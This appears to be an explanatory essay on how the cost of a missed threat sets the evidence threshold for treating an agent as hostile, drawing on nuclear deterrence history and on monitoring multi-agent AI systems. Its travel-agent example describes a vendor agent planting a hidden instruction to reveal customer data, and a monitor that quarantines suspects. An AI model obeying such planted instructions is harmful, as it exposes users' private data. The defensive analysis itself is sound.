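# Lowering the cost of a missed threat so that agents can demand more evidence before treating another as hostile

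## How the cost of a missed threat sets the threshold for judging an agent hostile

States, companies and computer programs must all decide how much evidence of hostility they need before treating another agent, whose intentions they cannot see, as an enemy. An agent that demands too little evidence will fight or shut out parties that meant no harm, while one that demands too much will sometimes let a real attacker strike first. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, has a short formula for setting this threshold, in which the losses at stake matter as much as the evidence. An agent that would be ruined by one missed attack has reason to act on weak evidence, but one that could survive the attack, repair the damage or punish the attacker afterwards can rationally wait for stronger evidence.

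Lowering the cost of a missed threat can therefore prevent some needless conflicts without better detection or more trust. Nuclear strategists were working on this approach by the 1950s. It is now also relevant to AI agents, which are software systems built on an AI model that act with some independence, for example by sending messages, running code or making payments. These agents increasingly work alongside agents that other firms built, and somebody has to decide when to cut one off.

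### Two ways to be wrong

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may be about to shoot, or he may only want to leave quietly. If the householder holds fire and the burglar shoots, the householder has missed a threat by treating a hostile agent as harmless. If he shoots a burglar who was about to leave, he has acted on a false alarm by treating an agent who would not have attacked as hostile.

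The same two errors arise between AI agents. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) describes a small travel-planning system in which a planner agent structures the itinerary, a research agent looks up routes and prices, and a vendor agent proposes things to book. All three post to a shared channel, where a monitoring program reports suspicious messages to a coordinator that can quarantine the sender. Suppose the vendor agent posts an offer with a hidden instruction to reveal the customer's personal data. If the coordinator leaves the vendor agent connected, it has missed a threat, and the instruction can reach every agent that reads the channel. If the offer was honest but oddly worded, quarantine is a false alarm and the customer loses the bookings.

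False alarms of this kind can reduce the work a team completes. In the tests in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), teams of AI agents whose defences isolated suspects completed 83% of their tasks, against 97% for teams whose defence corrected a suspect's reasoning and kept the agent on the team. The gap is only a rough guide to the harm from false alarms, since isolating an agent that really is compromised also leaves the team with one fewer worker.

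A detector can miss a threat or raise a false alarm. Money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but with a given detector, reducing one increases the other. Schelling gives the example of a military warning system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. If the crew demands less evidence before reacting, it will react to more planes but also to more seagulls.

### The threshold formula

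Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the other agent is hostile. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed threat. An agent that responds loses F if the other was harmless, so its expected loss from error is (1 − p)F. An agent that waits loses M if the other was hostile, so its expected loss from error is pM. Responding is the better choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

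p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* and show how to get F and M from any table of payoffs. In each state ("the other is hostile" or "the other is harmless"), the cost of an action is the best payoff available in that state minus the payoff of that action. This makes the cost zero for the right action and equal to the lost payoff for the wrong one.

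In the table, F is 200, in any unit, and M varies. The last column assumes that 1% of the agents one meets are hostile.

| Cost of a missed threat (M) | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.7% | about 20 |
| 200 | 50% | 99 |
| 50 | 80% | 396 |

The other agent is the same in every row. An agent with M = 1,000 should respond even to a party that is probably harmless (a five-in-six chance at the threshold), whereas an agent with M = 50 should tolerate a party that is more likely hostile than not.

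The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the observation is if the other agent is hostile than if it is harmless. Multiplying the starting odds of hostility by this ratio gives the odds after the evidence. A base rate of 1% means starting odds of 1 to 99, and the threshold is odds of F to M, so the agent needs a likelihood ratio of 99 × F/M to judge the other hostile. That ratio is 19.8, 99 and 396 for the three values of M. Cutting the cost of a missed threat to a twentieth makes the agent demand evidence twenty times as strong.

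Gosmar and Dahl tested their monitor on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. In its best configuration, it wrongly flagged 11% of the benign messages, and its overall score implies that it caught about 84% of the attacks. One alert therefore has a likelihood ratio between seven and eight. At a 1% base rate, it raises the probability of hostility to about 7%, too little for quarantine even in the top row of the table. If alerts were independent, two would justify quarantine in the top row, and three would justify it in the middle row and, barely, the bottom one. But a monitor that misreads one harmless message from a vendor will probably misread the next for the same reason.

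Where independent evidence keeps arriving, a high threshold requires only a few more observations. For the same reason, according to *Removable Defects* (2026), the evidence needed to keep misses rare enough to survive grows only with the logarithm of the possible loss. The paper also treats the threshold as an economic quantity that operators must be able to move when the stakes change, "toward paranoia" if they rise. Many systems instead use a fixed cut-off such as 50%, which makes sense only if a false alarm and a miss cost the same. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which covers teams that sift security alerts for an organisation's computer network, proposes replacing fixed cut-offs with the formula F/(F + M).

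Medicine has used the rule for decades to decide when to treat a patient who might have a disease, and doctors can also work backwards from a patient's threshold to how the patient weighs the two errors. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a patient who would accept treatment at a 5% risk of disease, and who therefore regards an untreated disease as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. By the same calculation, a coordinator that quarantines an agent at a 5% risk of hostility is acting as though a missed attack were 19 times as bad as a wrongful quarantine, whether or not anyone chose that ratio.

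### The loss from an attack and the loss from waiting

M is the extra damage that comes from having waited, rather than the total damage the attack does. The two are nearly equal in an example from the psychiatrist Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*. An animal hears a noise that may be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and gives complete protection, while an attack loses the animal 10,000, so it should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Since fleeing uses 100 calories even when the lion is real, the extra loss from staying put is 9,900, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is the 1% that Nesse gives.

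The damage from an attack differs from M, the loss from missing it, when responding gives only partial protection. Suppose an attacked agent loses 1,300 if it waited and 300 if it responded at once, so M is 1,000. With F at 200, the threshold is 16.7%. Armour that reduces the damage by 300 in both cases leaves the agent much better off but doesn't change the threshold. Backup copies that help only an agent caught unprepared might reduce the 1,300 to 500, which lowers M to 200 and raises the threshold to 50%. If the agent would lose 1,300 whatever it did, M is zero, and even certainty of an attack gives no reason to respond. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* uses a medical version of the same rule, in which the benefit of treatment is the difference in outcome between treating and not treating a sick patient, so a grave disease that no treatment helps gives no reason to treat.

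A measure that deters attackers lowers p, the probability of attack, but may leave M unchanged. If the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the agent with M = 1,000 keeps its threshold of 16.7% but needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 200, rather than 20, to reach it. The agent looks more patient because evidence with a ratio of 20 now raises the probability of hostility to only about 2%, but it is no more willing than before to wait once that probability passes 16.7%. A measure that lowers M may also change how often others attack.

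Small language models, at least, have trouble keeping probabilities separate from stakes. Yamin and colleagues asked six of them for the probability of an event, then gave them a decision about the same event and stated the stakes. The evidence had not changed, but the models' stated probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. When the models answered without first reasoning step by step, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Step-by-step reasoning reduced that error rate to 5–8% in three of the six models, and training on worked examples lowered it further in most settings. The decisions were mostly commercial and medical, and earlier evaluations had found the largest models fairly coherent, so this is a warning about agents built on small models more than about AI agents in general.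 An agent with this flaw would not reliably wait for more evidence of hostility when its owner made attacks survivable.

### States that can afford to wait

The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, brought the same reasoning to relations between states. The security dilemma is the problem that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Jervis lays out four outcomes for a state and its rival, each of which can cooperate (C) or defect (D), with the state's own move written first:

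- CC: both cooperate.
- CD: the state cooperates and the rival exploits it.
- DC: the state exploits a cooperative rival.
- DD: both defect, which may mean an arms race or a war.

Against a hostile rival, a state gets CD if it waits and DD if it responds, and M is the difference in payoff between them. Against a harmless rival, it gets CC if it waits and DC if it responds, and F is the difference in payoff between those outcomes. Schelling had already compared the two losses in a footnote to his model of surprise attack, as the ratio of the loss from mistakenly attacking to the loss from mistakenly failing to attack.

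The formula assumes that F is positive, meaning that the state would rather live with a harmless neighbour than exploit it. This holds for a state with a preemptive motive, which would attack only for fear of being attacked. A state with a predatory motive does better at DC than at CC, so no reduction in M will make it wait. M can also shrink because war becomes more terrible. If DD becomes worse than being exploited, the state prefers to give in, and Jervis notes that a rival who can credibly threaten a breakdown can then extract concessions.

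Jervis's central claim is about CD, the outcome in which a state cooperates and its rival defects. States that can withstand being cheated, or that a surprise attack cannot destroy, "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace". A tolerable CD in effect lets a state wait for its rival to move and then respond, instead of choosing at the same moment and defecting in case the rival does. In Jervis's opposite case, a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to abandon the group's stag for a rabbit, even if he trusts his companions, because he could not survive being wrong about them.

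His historical example is Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars, which ended in 1815. Britain was an island with a stable political order. Small wars and border changes on the Continent did not affect its vital interests, revolutions abroad did not spread to it, and it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were plain and still stop him. Austria had strong powers on every side, so it would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor's intentions were clear. Foreign revolutions also encouraged its own dissidents. Metternich, who directed Austrian policy, therefore claimed a right to intervene in other states' internal affairs and wanted the great powers to regulate most disputes together. British leaders rejected this doctrine and preferred a looser arrangement.

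In the formula's terms, Britain had a low M and could wait for strong evidence, while Austria had a high M and acted on weak evidence. Austria also lacked time, since more observations would have settled most doubts about a neighbour, but too late to be useful. This comparison illustrates the claim but doesn't test it, because the two countries differed in their politics as well as their geography.

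Governments also misjudge M, and a decision to wait is only as sound as their estimate of it. They may also argue about M while appearing to argue about the enemy. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two sides disagreed about how much harm waiting would do. In the 1930s Britain was slower than France to see Germany as a threat and tried conciliation. That policy would have suited a Germany with limited grievances, but Jervis writes that it "helped destroy Europe".

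### Ways of lowering M, and their price

An agent can lower M through resilience, the ability to keep working or recover after a successful attack. It can also maintain survivable retaliation, the ability to punish an attacker even after absorbing the attack, so that it can wait without losing its power to respond. Or it can make its first response reversible by taking a protective step that it can undo with little loss if the alarm proves false. For example, once an agent has put a suspicious payment on hold, it risks much less by waiting for more evidence before banning the payer.

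The agent should compare the cost of each of these measures with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose F is 200 and p is 30%. With M at 1,000, the agent responds, and its expected loss from false alarms is 140. With M at 200, it waits, and its expected loss from missed threats is 60. Cutting M therefore saves 80, so the measure is worthwhile if it costs less than 80 per encounter. If p is 1%, the agent waits in either case, and the measure saves only 8. Splitting one large deal into many small ones, which Jervis recommends because each side then risks little at every step, could easily cost more than that in extra paperwork.

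This calculation leaves out the benefit to the other agent. When p = 30%, the other agent is harmless in 70% of encounters, and the measure spares it an undeserved attack or quarantine. Jervis makes a related point that a state able to survive being cheated can keep fewer arms, and so frightens its neighbours less. Because the agent that funds the measure gets only part of the benefit, it will tend to spend too little on it. But protection can also harm others. Jervis warns that a state that becomes invulnerable by being stronger than the others can exploit them, and that they will arm in response.

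## Nuclear forces that could survive a first strike

The case for nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate grew out of a 1951 US Air Force question about how to base its nuclear bombers overseas. The Air Force put the question to the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that it largely funded. RAND's head of economics passed it to Albert Wohlstetter, a logician who had spent the previous few years trying to mass-produce prefabricated houses. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), Wohlstetter at first took it for a routine logistics exercise.

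The Air Force already planned to send its medium-range bombers, in a crisis, from about 30 bases in the United States to about 70 overseas, nearly all of them closer to the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter's team compared possible sites by their distance from the targets, from the best points for entering Soviet airspace, from supplies, and from Soviet airfields. A base closer to its targets saved fuel but was easier for Soviet bombers to reach. In March 1953 the team recommended relying mainly on bases in the United States, which was also much cheaper.

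In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) estimated that, with the same resources, the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on nearby bases as on bases an ocean away. Its missiles would be more than twice as accurate at the shorter range, and the defenders would have very little warning. By then the U.S. Air Force had brought many bombers home and used its overseas bases chiefly for refuelling.

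### Striking first and striking second

The basing study led Wohlstetter to a distinction that most public debate had missed. First-strike capability is a force's ability to do great damage when its owner chooses the moment, while second-strike capability is its ability to do great damage even after an enemy has attacked it. A country may have a large first-strike capability and hardly any second-strike capability, because one old atomic bomb dropped on an airfield can destroy a whole fleet of modern jets.

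One journalist of the time argued that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack, even if the ten stood at separate places in very strong shelters. Schelling made the same point with less extreme numbers, arguing that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of survival.

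The owner of a strike-first force has a high M, the extra loss from having waited. If the warning is real and the owner waits, it loses its weapons and its ability to retaliate. The owner of a strike-second force would lose much less by waiting.

Wohlstetter thought that strike-second forces were hard to build. He listed six hurdles that any such force has to clear:

1. It must operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, and without accidents or false alarms that could start a war. Spreading bombers over more bases helps only up to a point. A squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years could, if unprotected, fall to a single missile costing 16 million.
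2. It must survive the attack. Bombers kept ready on the ground had a good chance against enemy bombers, which radar would see coming, but almost none against missiles fired from the sea. Missiles in scattered shelters or on submarines would do better.
3. Somebody must decide to retaliate and get the order through. Submarines and airborne bombers are weak here, because an enemy can jam long-distance radio and destroy communication centres.
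4. The weapons must reach enemy territory with enough fuel. In the early 1960s most American bombers, or the tankers that refuelled them, would still have to land overseas at some point.
5. They must get past the enemy's fighters and defensive missiles. The small missiles that were easiest to hide could carry few decoys.
6. They must destroy the target in spite of shelters. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unprotected city of 900,000. Good shelters would raise the number needed to about 60, and shelters in deep rock might raise it to more than a thousand.

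A force has to clear all six hurdles, so modest weaknesses compound. If each weapon had an 80% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, only about a third of the force would complete its mission (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Measures that help at one hurdle tend to hurt at another. For example, putting missiles on submarines works well for the second hurdle but makes the third harder.

Wohlstetter worried about a "very unpleasant interaction" between surviving an attack and avoiding accidents. Keeping forces on alert, dispersing them and moving them around protects them from a deliberate strike, which makes waiting less dangerous for their owner. But these measures also give more people control of more weapons and less time to think, which makes an unintended war more likely.

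When Wohlstetter was writing, the United States was placing intermediate-range missiles called Thor and Jupiter in Europe, and press reports suggested that they would have no bomb-resistant shelters. The missiles were within easy range of Soviet forces and unlikely to survive an attack, but they could have hit those forces hard in a surprise attack. Wohlstetter warned that such weapons would look like preparation for a first strike and would tend to provoke a war rather than deter one.

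He was arguing for a more expensive defence. His forecast that America might lose its ability to deter sometime in the 1960s relied on estimates of Soviet missile building that turned out too high, but the distinction between the two kinds of force doesn't depend on that forecast.

### Schelling's surprise-attack game

Wohlstetter compared a world of strike-first forces to a gunfight in a Western, in which only the man who shoots first has a reasonable hope of living. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) tried to model this kind of situation mathematically. He wanted to know whether two rational players who both prefer peace could reason their way into war because each fears that the other fears an attack.

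In his game, two states each choose whether to attack or wait. The payoffs to one of them are:

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 1 | −h |
| State attacks | h | 0 |

In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack is worth h, and suffering one is worth −h. If both states attack at once, each gets 0, which is a reference point and doesn't mean that such a war would be harmless. If h is below 1, both states prefer peace to any other outcome, so neither has a predatory motive. Schelling then adds a probability P, known to both sides, that the rival will attack even though it shouldn't, whether because of madness, an accident, or a secret preference for war.

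The expected payoffs are:

Waiting: (1 − P) × 1 + P × (−h)

Attacking: (1 − P) × h + P × 0

Waiting is better when 1 − P − Ph is larger than h − Ph. The two Ph terms cancel, and the condition for waiting becomes:

P < 1 − h

If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much to a state as peace, the state should wait as long as its chance of being attacked is below 50%. If a surprise attack is worth 90% as much, the state should wait only if that chance is below 10%.

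Because Schelling uses the same h for the gain from surprising the rival and for the loss from being surprised, his condition hides the separate effect of the loss. Let the loss be l instead, so that a state that waits while its rival attacks gets −l. Waiting is then better when (1 − P)(1 − h) is larger than Pl, which gives:

P < (1 − h) / (1 − h + l)

This is the threshold formula F/(F + M), with 1 − h as F and l as M. When h is 0.5, cutting l from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the tolerable probability of attack from 50% to 83%.

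No government would sit calmly through an 83% chance of nuclear attack, and nobody can measure h or l for a real country. The formula is useful for the direction of the effect, and for showing that one side's protection changes the choices of both. If state A makes its forces hard to destroy, A loses less when surprised. Its rival B also gains less from surprising A. Suppose protection cuts each of these amounts from 0.5 to 0.1:

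| Whose forces are protected | A's threshold | B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Neither's | 50% | 50% |
| A's only | 83% | 64% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

B becomes more patient even though its own forces have not improved, because it now has less to gain from an unnecessary war.

Schelling found that this game doesn't produce a spiral of fear, in which suspicion gradually builds on itself. Either the known probabilities alone give one state good reason to strike, or both hold back. With h at 0.5 and a 20% chance of irrational attack on each side, mutual waiting is worth 0.64 to each state and attacking a waiting rival is worth 0.4, so both wait. The fear of war lowers the value of peace but doesn't change either state's decision. If the chance is 80% for each, mutual waiting is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. If only one of them is that unreliable, the reliable one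 does better to attack first, and the unreliable one, knowing this, attacks too.

### Warning systems and false alarms

In Schelling's model, the spiral arises because each side has a warning system that makes mistakes. Let R be the probability that the system recognises a real attack, and B the probability that it raises a false alarm and so causes an attack on an innocent rival. With the same equipment, raising R also raises B, so each state has to choose how sensitive to make its system.

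Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival will attack, and that h is 0.5. A sensitive setting catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases with no attack. A cautious setting catches 70% and gives a false alarm in 1%. If l, the loss from surprise, is 0.5, the expected loss from errors is 0.025 with the sensitive setting and 0.034 with the cautious one, so the state should choose the sensitive setting. If protection cuts l to 0.1, the expected losses fall to 0.021 and 0.010, and the cautious setting is better. Switching to it lowers the chance of attacking a peaceful rival by mistake from 5% to 1%.

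The rival benefits from that change and may respond in kind. In Schelling's model, each side keeps adjusting its settings in response to the other's. When one side becomes more prone to false alarms, the other faces a greater danger of attack and usually makes its own system more sensitive, which increases the danger to the first. If each side adds half a percentage point to its false-alarm rate for every point the other adds, an initial rise of one point on one side grows to 1.33 points on that side before the process settles. If each adds 0.9 of a point, the initial rise grows to more than five points, and if each adds a full point or more, the process never settles. These figures come from Schelling's multiplier, 1/(1 − ab), where a and b are the points each side adds for every point the other adds.

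Wilson (2019) recounts in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* that Wohlstetter recommended in 1956 getting bombers into the air within minutes of a warning, accepting that a force that responds to ambiguous evidence must also respond to false alarms. By October 1957, up to a third of the American bomber force was on fifteen-minute alert. When its commander briefed the government the following spring, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviet Union might mistake such flights for an attack and launch its own weapons. The Air Force relied on a procedure for recalling the bombers, but missiles could not be recalled once launched.

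Schelling's equations imply that if both sides are equally likely to launch a deliberate attack, and a successful surprise attack is worth less to each than peace, the best arrangement that treats them alike is for neither to have a warning system. They would suffer more successful surprise attacks but no wars from false alarms. Schelling saw little hope of enforcing even an agreement to make warning systems less sensitive. Inspectors can count radars but can't see how long an officer will wait to be sure, and a violation may lead to war rather than legal action.

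A country can make its promise of patience more credible by visibly basing its missiles underground or on submarines, where they could survive a first strike. Schelling argued that if each side knew its own forces would survive and that it couldn't destroy the other's, there would be "less need to react quickly to what might prove to be a false alarm". He also thought the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system, since an unreliable system endangers both countries.

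The protection has to last, though. A country that receives a serious warning can put many more bombers in the air than usual, where an attack on their bases can't reach them. This lets it wait for a day or two. But fuel runs out and crews get tired, and an enemy may hold off until the planes have to land. As that moment approaches, the country is more tempted to use the bombers while they are still safe. Schelling advised accepting a weaker alert that could last longer, and preparing in advance to use the extra days for emergency negotiations. If M falls only temporarily, the owner has to decide before it rises again.

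Wilson traces Schelling's idea of "stable" deterrence to his training as an economist in the 1940s, when he built models of national income in which two quantities adjust to each other until they settle. Strategists often treat this stability as following from the logic of rational choice, but in the warning model neither side anticipates the other's reaction or deliberately decides to go to war. Wohlstetter and others then attached the idea to basing policies they had worked out years earlier. This history doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but because the policies came first, the model gives them little independent support. The absence of nuclear war since then doesn't settle the matter either, because many other things may explain it.

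### Why more missiles could be safer than fewer

Schelling used simple arithmetic to show that disarmament and stability can conflict. Suppose a country can punish an attacker severely enough only if 100 of its missiles survive the attack. Each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. The attacker fires all its missiles at once, or at least can't see which targets it has already hit.

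Suppose each shot has a 50% chance of destroying a missile, and the attacker must leave the defender with no more than 100. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker must destroy half, and one shot at each will do that on average. If the defender has 400, the attacker must destroy three-quarters, which takes two shots at each, since a missile has a one-in-four chance of surviving both. If the defender has 800, the attacker must destroy seven-eighths, which takes three shots at each.

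| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Attacker's missiles needed | Attacker's missiles per defending missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 3/4 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 7/8 | 2,400 | 3 |

An attacker needs slightly more than these numbers to push the survivors below 100. At 200 missiles each, the two sides are nearly able to disarm one another, and a few hidden missiles could let one side do it. At 800 each, a cheat would have to hide about 1,600, so neither side needs to panic if it falls a little behind. A treaty that cut both forces from 800 to 200 might therefore make each side quicker to act on a doubtful warning.

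Schelling called this a greatly simplified view and didn't offer it as a strong argument for arms races. It depends especially on the assumption that each missile can attack only one target. Later missiles carried several warheads, each able to strike a different place. If each side had 800 missiles with three warheads apiece, it would have 2,400 warheads and could again reduce the other side to 100 missiles. Large numbers had helped because an attack required more missiles than the attacker had, which was no longer true once each missile carried several warheads.

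The arithmetic also assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others. If all the defender's missiles shared a weakness, such as a design fault or a single communication line, extra missiles would add much less protection than the table suggests.

### Helping an opponent protect its weapons

For the same reason, Schelling recommended protecting the enemy's forces as well as one's own. He compared the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because "only then can they do business together."

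If A pays to protect B's nuclear forces from a first strike by A, A gives up some of its ability to win a war by surprise. In return, B becomes much less likely to attack out of fear, because it no longer has to strike first to avoid losing its forces. In the earlier table, once A's forces are safe, protecting B's raises B's threshold from 64% to 90%.

Schelling's version of the argument even covers some states that would rather win a war than live in peace. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 1.2, which is more than peace. If surprise always works, attacking is always the better choice, and both sides end up with 0. Now suppose that better warning or better shelters cut the chance of achieving surprise to one half. An attempted surprise is then worth only 0.6 on average, and the condition for waiting becomes P < 1 − 0.6, or 40%. The state would still rather win than live in peace,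 but that preference no longer gives it a good reason to attack. Lowering M alone couldn't have done this. Protection works here by making the attack itself worth less.

A country that does not intend to strike first should not want to be the only one with invulnerable submarines. Schelling thought the American navy had to search hard for ways to detect Soviet submarines, partly to learn how to hide its own, while hoping that no such way existed. Giving up some ability to launch a surprise attack may be a good bargain if the other side does the same. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005; first published in 1960) describes this kind of cooperation as a common interest that "does not depend on trust and good faith".

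Deciding which weapons to give up is harder. The 1960 article points out that a satellite used to warn of an attack may later be used to guide one, and that a ban on accurate guidance might turn out to have blocked the mobile missiles that were hardest to destroy, so any agreement based on such judgements can go out of date before the two sides sign it.

### Safe weapons and exposed cities

Even with these measures, Wohlstetter knew of no reliable way to prevent enormous damage to American cities in a surprise attack. Cities can't be moved underground or out to sea, and a defence with a 50% chance of stopping a large bomb would give a city's inhabitants little comfort. The same defence could be very valuable around a missile base, because deterrence requires only some of the weapons to survive.

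The possible damage from an attack therefore remained greater than any in history, while the loss from waiting fell. A nuclear power that waits may lose its weapons and its ability to retaliate, and it gives up the chance to destroy some of the enemy's weapons before they are launched. Protecting its own forces reduces the first loss. When the enemy's forces are also protected, the second loss shrinks too, because an early strike would no longer save many lives at home. A leader facing a doubtful warning would then gain little by striking quickly.

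Schelling called a weapon that can kill only civilians "profoundly defensive" because it gives its owner no reason to strike first, whereas an accurate missile that can destroy other missiles does give its owner a reason. He compared the vulnerability of both sides to the old practice of rulers exchanging hostages to guarantee a promise, except that the hostages were now entire populations who stayed at home. Missile defence could upset this arrangement by protecting the hostages.

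This kind of safety is hard to defend morally, and its logic also has a gap. A surviving force keeps the power to retaliate, but it doesn't give the survivors a reason to do so once their own cities are gone. Deterrence works if the attacker thinks retaliation is likely enough that attacking isn't worth the risk. Leaders will wait only if they also trust their own system to respond if they turn out to be wrong.

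### Perimeter and the fear of losing the leadership

Soviet leaders had a particular reason to doubt this, because a strike on Moscow could kill everyone with the authority to fire the missiles. Deep silos don't solve this problem, which is Wohlstetter's third hurdle. Even a leader with well-protected missiles could have a high M, because if he waited, he might lose the chance to give the order.

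In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even after its leaders were dead. By the usual account, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker could then order a strike if the system's sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the crew had lost contact with the high command. To give the order, the crew would launch rockets that flew across the country, transmitting it to the surviving missiles. Western writers often call the system the "Dead Hand", although on this account people still had to launch the rockets.

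Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, argued that Perimeter made war by mistake less likely, and the journalist David Hoffman popularized the claim. A leader who received an unclear warning no longer had to decide within minutes whether to fire or risk losing the ability to fire. He could switch the system on and wait, because the missiles would still launch if the attack was real and would stay in place if the alarm was false.

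This claim fits the threshold formula well. It also answers the common complaint that Perimeter gave the Soviet Union no deterrence because it was kept secret. Secrecy did prevent Perimeter from lowering the probability of an American attack, but Soviet leaders knew about the system, so it could still reduce what they expected to lose by waiting.

The evidence that Perimeter worked this way is thin. It comes largely from people close to the system, who had reason to view it favorably, and there is no public record of a leader who held back a launch because Perimeter was on. To rely on the system, a leader would also have had to believe that it would work after a nuclear attack, which nobody could fully test. Russian officers have said that it is still in service, but outsiders can't verify its condition or how much of it is now automatic.

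Perimeter also created dangers. It moved the final decision from a national leader to a few officers underground, cut off from news and under extreme stress. A nuclear accident combined with a communications failure might look to them like the start of a war. Switching the system on could also alarm an enemy who noticed. The net effect depends on whether the leaders' mistakes it prevented were more likely than the officers' mistakes it made possible, and no public evidence allows that comparison.

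### What better sensors could undo

Concealment has become more important to retaliation as missiles have become more accurate. Schelling anticipated this in 1960. Once an enemy can hit any weapon it locates and destroy any weapon it hits, concrete no longer provides enough protection, and the weapons have to stay hidden. Submarines hide under water, and mobile land missiles move between hiding places.

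Better sensors threaten both submarines and forces hidden on land. Satellites with cameras and radar can search large areas of land, and underwater sensors can listen for submarines. AI could help by sifting the results faster than human analysts can and by combining faint signs from several sources. Countries keep secret how close they have come to finding each other's hidden forces this way, and specialists disagree about how well these methods can work.

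To disarm a country in a first strike, an attacker would have to find nearly all of its nuclear weapons at nearly the same time. If the country has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is only 35%. The attacker would need a 99% chance against each submarine to raise the overall chance to 90%. Mobile missiles are also hard to target, because a photograph of a launcher is out of date once the launcher drives away. The attacker has to keep tracking the launcher until the warhead arrives.

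Those figures are reassuring only if the attempts are independent. A single breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine of the same type at once, and a shared design fault could disable a whole force of buried missiles. A country can protect itself against this by keeping some missiles at sea, some on the road and some in silos, because no one method is likely to find or destroy them all.

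Sensors also have peaceful uses that are hard to separate from the dangerous ones. A country that can watch its rival's forces can see when no attack is coming, which should make it slower to act on a false alarm. But it can also see when the rival is weak. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once grounded a very large part of the American bomber force. Knowing that such things happen would be of little use to an enemy, but an enemy who saw it happening would know it had a few days to attack safely.

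Technology for tracking submarines could make governments less willing to wait for strong evidence, even if it doesn't work. A leader who suspects that the enemy can follow his submarines has a higher M, whether or not he is right. He may put more forces on alert, let junior commanders fire without orders, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives. Each step makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. If a real breakthrough stayed secret, however, the submarines' owner would keep waiting for strong evidence and relying on protection it had already lost.

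## Bombers that could be recalled and missiles that could not

A bomber can turn back after it has taken off. In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, relied on this in a procedure it called "fail-safe" and later "positive control". After a serious but ambiguous warning, crews would take off and head for their targets, then return to base unless they received a specific order to continue.

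The procedure matters most when a radio fails. A crew that hears nothing turns back, which does no harm if the alarm was false and weakens the retaliation by one bomber if it was real. Under the opposite rule, crews fly on unless recalled, so a crew that misses the recall after a false alarm starts a war. Wohlstetter thought this "perhaps the worst" of all the poor ways to start one. He added that many hundreds of aircraft and repeated false alarms would make accidental war almost certain.

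He gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose 300 bombers take off at each alarm, and each has a one in a thousand chance of missing the recall message. The chance that all 300 receive it is 0.999^300, or 74%, so a single false alarm has a 26% chance of sending at least one bomber on to its target. Over ten false alarms, that chance rises to 95%. Under positive control, the same radio failures would not start a war after a false alarm, and in a real attack they would keep about one bomber in a thousand from its target.

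This arithmetic assumes that the radios fail independently. In a real war the enemy could jam the frequencies or destroy the transmitters, and then the whole force might turn back. Positive control removes a danger that comes with every false alarm, but it makes retaliation depend on getting an order through while under attack.

Sending bombers up provisionally protects them at once and, in Wohlstetter's words, "extends the period for final commitment". If the Air Force had instead kept them on the ground until the evidence was clear, they would have been easier to destroy, which would have made an attack more likely.

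Launching a missile commits its owner to the attack. Any device for recalling or diverting it might fail, and an enemy who learned the signal could use it to stop a real retaliation. Wohlstetter concluded that leaders would need much clearer evidence to launch missiles than to send up bombers, would take longer to decide, and would be less likely to go ahead at all. Where several allied governments had to agree, as with the missiles then going to Europe, they could also disagree about what the evidence meant. Missiles were therefore slower than bombers for this kind of decision, although the public thought of them as push-button weapons.

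### Adding a third option to the threshold formula

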